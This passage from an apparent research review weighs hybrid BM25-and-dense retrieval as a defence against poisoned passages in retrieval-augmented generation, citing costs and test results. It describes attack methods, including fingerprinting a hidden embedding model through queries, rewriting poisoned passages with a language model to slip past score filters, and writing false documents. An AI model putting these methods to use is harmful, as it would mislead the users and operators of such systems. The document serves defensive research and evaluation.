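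Some embedding models can supply a third list. BGE-M3 produces an ordinary vector and a weight for each relevant word in a text, and the word weights support a kind of keyword search. When Wang and colleagues added the resulting list to BM25 and BGE-M3's dense ranking, RRF's results improved on nine of the 11 datasets. The security benefit is less certain because both BGE-M3 lists come from the same network. If a poisoned passage ranked first in both, a genuine passage with the same rank in all three lists would have to be 31st or better to beat it. With only BM25 and the dense list, 61st or better would be enough.

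Replacing BM25 with a neural keyword model improves quality little, if at all. When Chauhan and Agarwal tried one called SPLADE, the average quality after fusion at α = 0.7 changed by between −0.012 and +0.022. A neural model would also give an attacker with full access another network whose gradients they could use.

The choice of embedding model may matter more than the choice of retriever paired with it. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Contriever unusually easy to attack, and the basic attack was far less effective against newer models. An operator who still relies on Contriever would probably gain more by replacing it than by adding a second retriever.

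### Storage and delay

Chauhan and Agarwal measured computing requirements on a desktop-class computer without a separate graphics processor. The table shows their results for TREC-COVID, a collection of about 171,000 medical abstracts. They estimated the indexing times for the two embedding models from smaller samples.

| Component | Index size | Time to build | Typical delay per query |
|---|---|---|---|
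| BM25 | 266 MB | 11.5 seconds | 4 ms |
| BGE-small | 263 MB | 71 minutes | 10 ms |
| BGE-large | 702 MB | 9.7 hours | – |
| Reranker, 30 passages | – | – | about 1,600 ms |

Adding BM25 to an existing dense system therefore takes little extra computing time. Adding a second embedding model takes much more, mainly because the model has to process the whole collection once. A graphics processor would speed up the neural models but not BM25.

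Storage becomes a bigger concern in large collections. For the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, Wang and colleagues report 2.9 GB for the text, 36 GB for BGE-M3's vectors and 254 GB for the token-level vectors that their best-performing method uses.

*SilentRetrieval* estimates that a reranker adds 100 to 200 milliseconds. Replacing its reranker with larger ones lowered the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top ten from 73.2% to between 68% and 69%, but added to the delay.

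Adding BM25 to the reranked system in *SilentRetrieval* still kept out some poisoned passages. BM25 takes only a few milliseconds per query, so this is a reason to keep it alongside a reranker, even though it may do little for quality. Once Chauhan and Agarwal had reranked the results, adding BM25 at α = 0.7 changed average quality by no more than 0.011 on six of the seven datasets.

### Does it help to keep the models secret?

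Passages optimised for one embedding model often fail on others, so it helps an attacker to know which model a system uses. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) shows that anyone who can query a system can often find this out, even if the operator hides the model's name.

If the system shows its search results, the attacker sends 20 ordinary questions and collects the passages that come back. They then search those passages with each model they suspect to see which one reproduces the results. If the system shows only a written answer, the attacker adds an optimised string to a harmless question. The string is meant to make one particular model retrieve passages about an unrelated subject, so an answer about that subject indicates that the system uses that model.

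Garra and colleagues tested 53 models, of which the attacker had access to 19. For the other 34, the correct conclusion was "unknown". The attack was right every time with ranked results, 94.3% of the time with three unordered results and 92.5% with answers alone. An attacker who always concluded "unknown" would be right 64% of the time, so these rates are less impressive than they look. The breakdown for OpenWebUI, with its query rewriting and a reranker switched on, is more informative. The attack identified 16 of the 19 known models and wrongly matched six of the 34 unknown ones to a known model.

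Secrecy therefore lasts only until someone probes the system. The answer-only attack needs 190 odd-looking queries, which an operator might notice, but 20 ordinary questions would attract no attention.

Garra and colleagues did not test hybrid systems, which should be harder to identify. A passage's place in a merged list depends on its rank in each full list, and the attacker can't reconstruct those ranks from the few passages the system returns. An ensemble also gives the attacker more combinations to consider, since 19 candidate models form 171 pairs. Both would slow the attacker down, but they can check many combinations on their own computer without sending more queries.

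Thornton suggests using a non-standard embedding model. This should work best if the attacker can't obtain the model, for example because the operator has fine-tuned it privately. Fine-tuning Contriever stopped nearly all token-replacement passages made for one version from working on the other. An attacker could still train an imitation of the model from the system's responses.

The same study also shows that changing the model often won't stop passages that contain words related to the target subject. Garra and colleagues found that their optimised strings often worked on many models because they contained such words, and they had to ban those words to make the strings specific to one model. With the ban, a string filled an average of 90 of the top 100 places with passages on the target subject for the intended model, and fewer than four for the others. This supports the earlier explanation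 that optimised text transfers because of shared words.

Hiding the retriever does not protect against attacks that work without knowledge of it, such as copying the question into a poisoned passage. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes another, in which a language model writes false documents that keep the vocabulary of a genuine one. This attack relies on dense retrievers favouring text written by language models, and on the shared words to rank well in keyword search.

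### Disagreement as a warning sign

If dense retrieval ranks a passage first and BM25 doesn't return it, someone may have optimised the passage for the embedding model. An operator could flag such passages for inspection, but legitimate passages that answer a question in words different from the question's show the same pattern.

Dense retrieval and BM25 often return different documents. In Chauhan and Agarwal's data, dense retrieval had a relevant document in its top ten when BM25 had none for 23% of financial questions, 20% of arguments and 6% of duplicate questions. A rule that flagged any dense result missing from BM25's top ten would flag every relevant document that dense retrieval found for those queries. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, the top ten from a dense search of the whole collection shared an average of 1.2 documents with the dense candidates chosen after a BM25 filter.

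Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries a day and one of them returns a poisoned passage. Even at the 6% rate, the rule would flag relevant documents for about 600 honest queries. Flagging only passages that dense retrieval ranks first and BM25 leaves out of its top 100 would reduce that number, but these figures don't show by how much.

Wei and colleagues came closest to testing the idea with a filter that removes passages whose BM25-style score is too low or too high. Only the lower limit detects disagreement. The table shows results on 100 Natural Questions queries with five poisoned passages each. Other parts of their defence stayed in place throughout.

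| Filter | Correct answers | Attacker's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 12% |
| Lower limit only | 70% | 12% |
| Upper limit only | 71% | 11% |
| Both limits | 77% | 5% |

Disagreement alone made no difference. Wei and colleagues conclude that the two limits complement each other, but it is unclear why they have so much more effect together than separately. The sample of 100 questions is also small. The poisoned passages came from attacks that mostly produce relevant text, so the test provides little evidence of how well a lower limit would catch gibberish.

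Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the score limits and used a language model to rewrite passages until their scores fell within those limits. On HotpotQA, with up to ten rewrites per question, the average number of poisoned passages that passed the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five. The answer success rate rose from 20% to 27%.

More fundamentally, disagreement between the retrievers flags the same passages that fusion already pushes down. Passages that copy the question or are optimised against both retrievers rank highly with both, so they raise no flag. A flag is more useful for detecting attempts to poison the collection, so that the operator can remove the passage before it succeeds on another query. Combining it with other signs, such as improbable wording or an unusually long vector, should reduce false alarms.

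### What a sound test needs

A fair comparison uses the same collection and the same measure of success for every retriever and attack. Thornton's results are hard to interpret because the joint attack was tested on only 3% of the collection used for the embedding-only attack. The measure should also cover exactly as many passages as the language model receives, and count any poisoned passage among them.

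Each retriever should be tested alone as well as in combination. Sung and colleagues did this for BM25 and LSA, and their other controls are also worth copying. They swapped the malicious instruction for ordinary text. For optimised passages, the equivalent control is the same text before optimisation. They also kept word weights and average document length fixed at their clean-collection values, so that any change in the results came from the added passages.

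Researchers should include attacks that use a passage containing a copy of the question, a passage optimised for one embedding model, and a passage optimised for the complete system by someone who knows the fusion rule and weights. They should repeat the last attack for each setting they compare, since a passage optimised for α = 0.7 may not be the best one against α = 0.3. They should also test embedding models other than Contriever.

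Sample size matters most when a defence appears perfect. Showing that an attack's success rate is below 1% would take about 370 independent attempts with no successes. Thornton's main test had 50 attempts.

Evaluations should report ordinary search quality alongside every security result, measured on queries that were not used to choose the weights. Otherwise, a rule that discards most of the genuine results could look like a strong defence. An average alone is not enough, because it can rise while a fifth of queries get worse.
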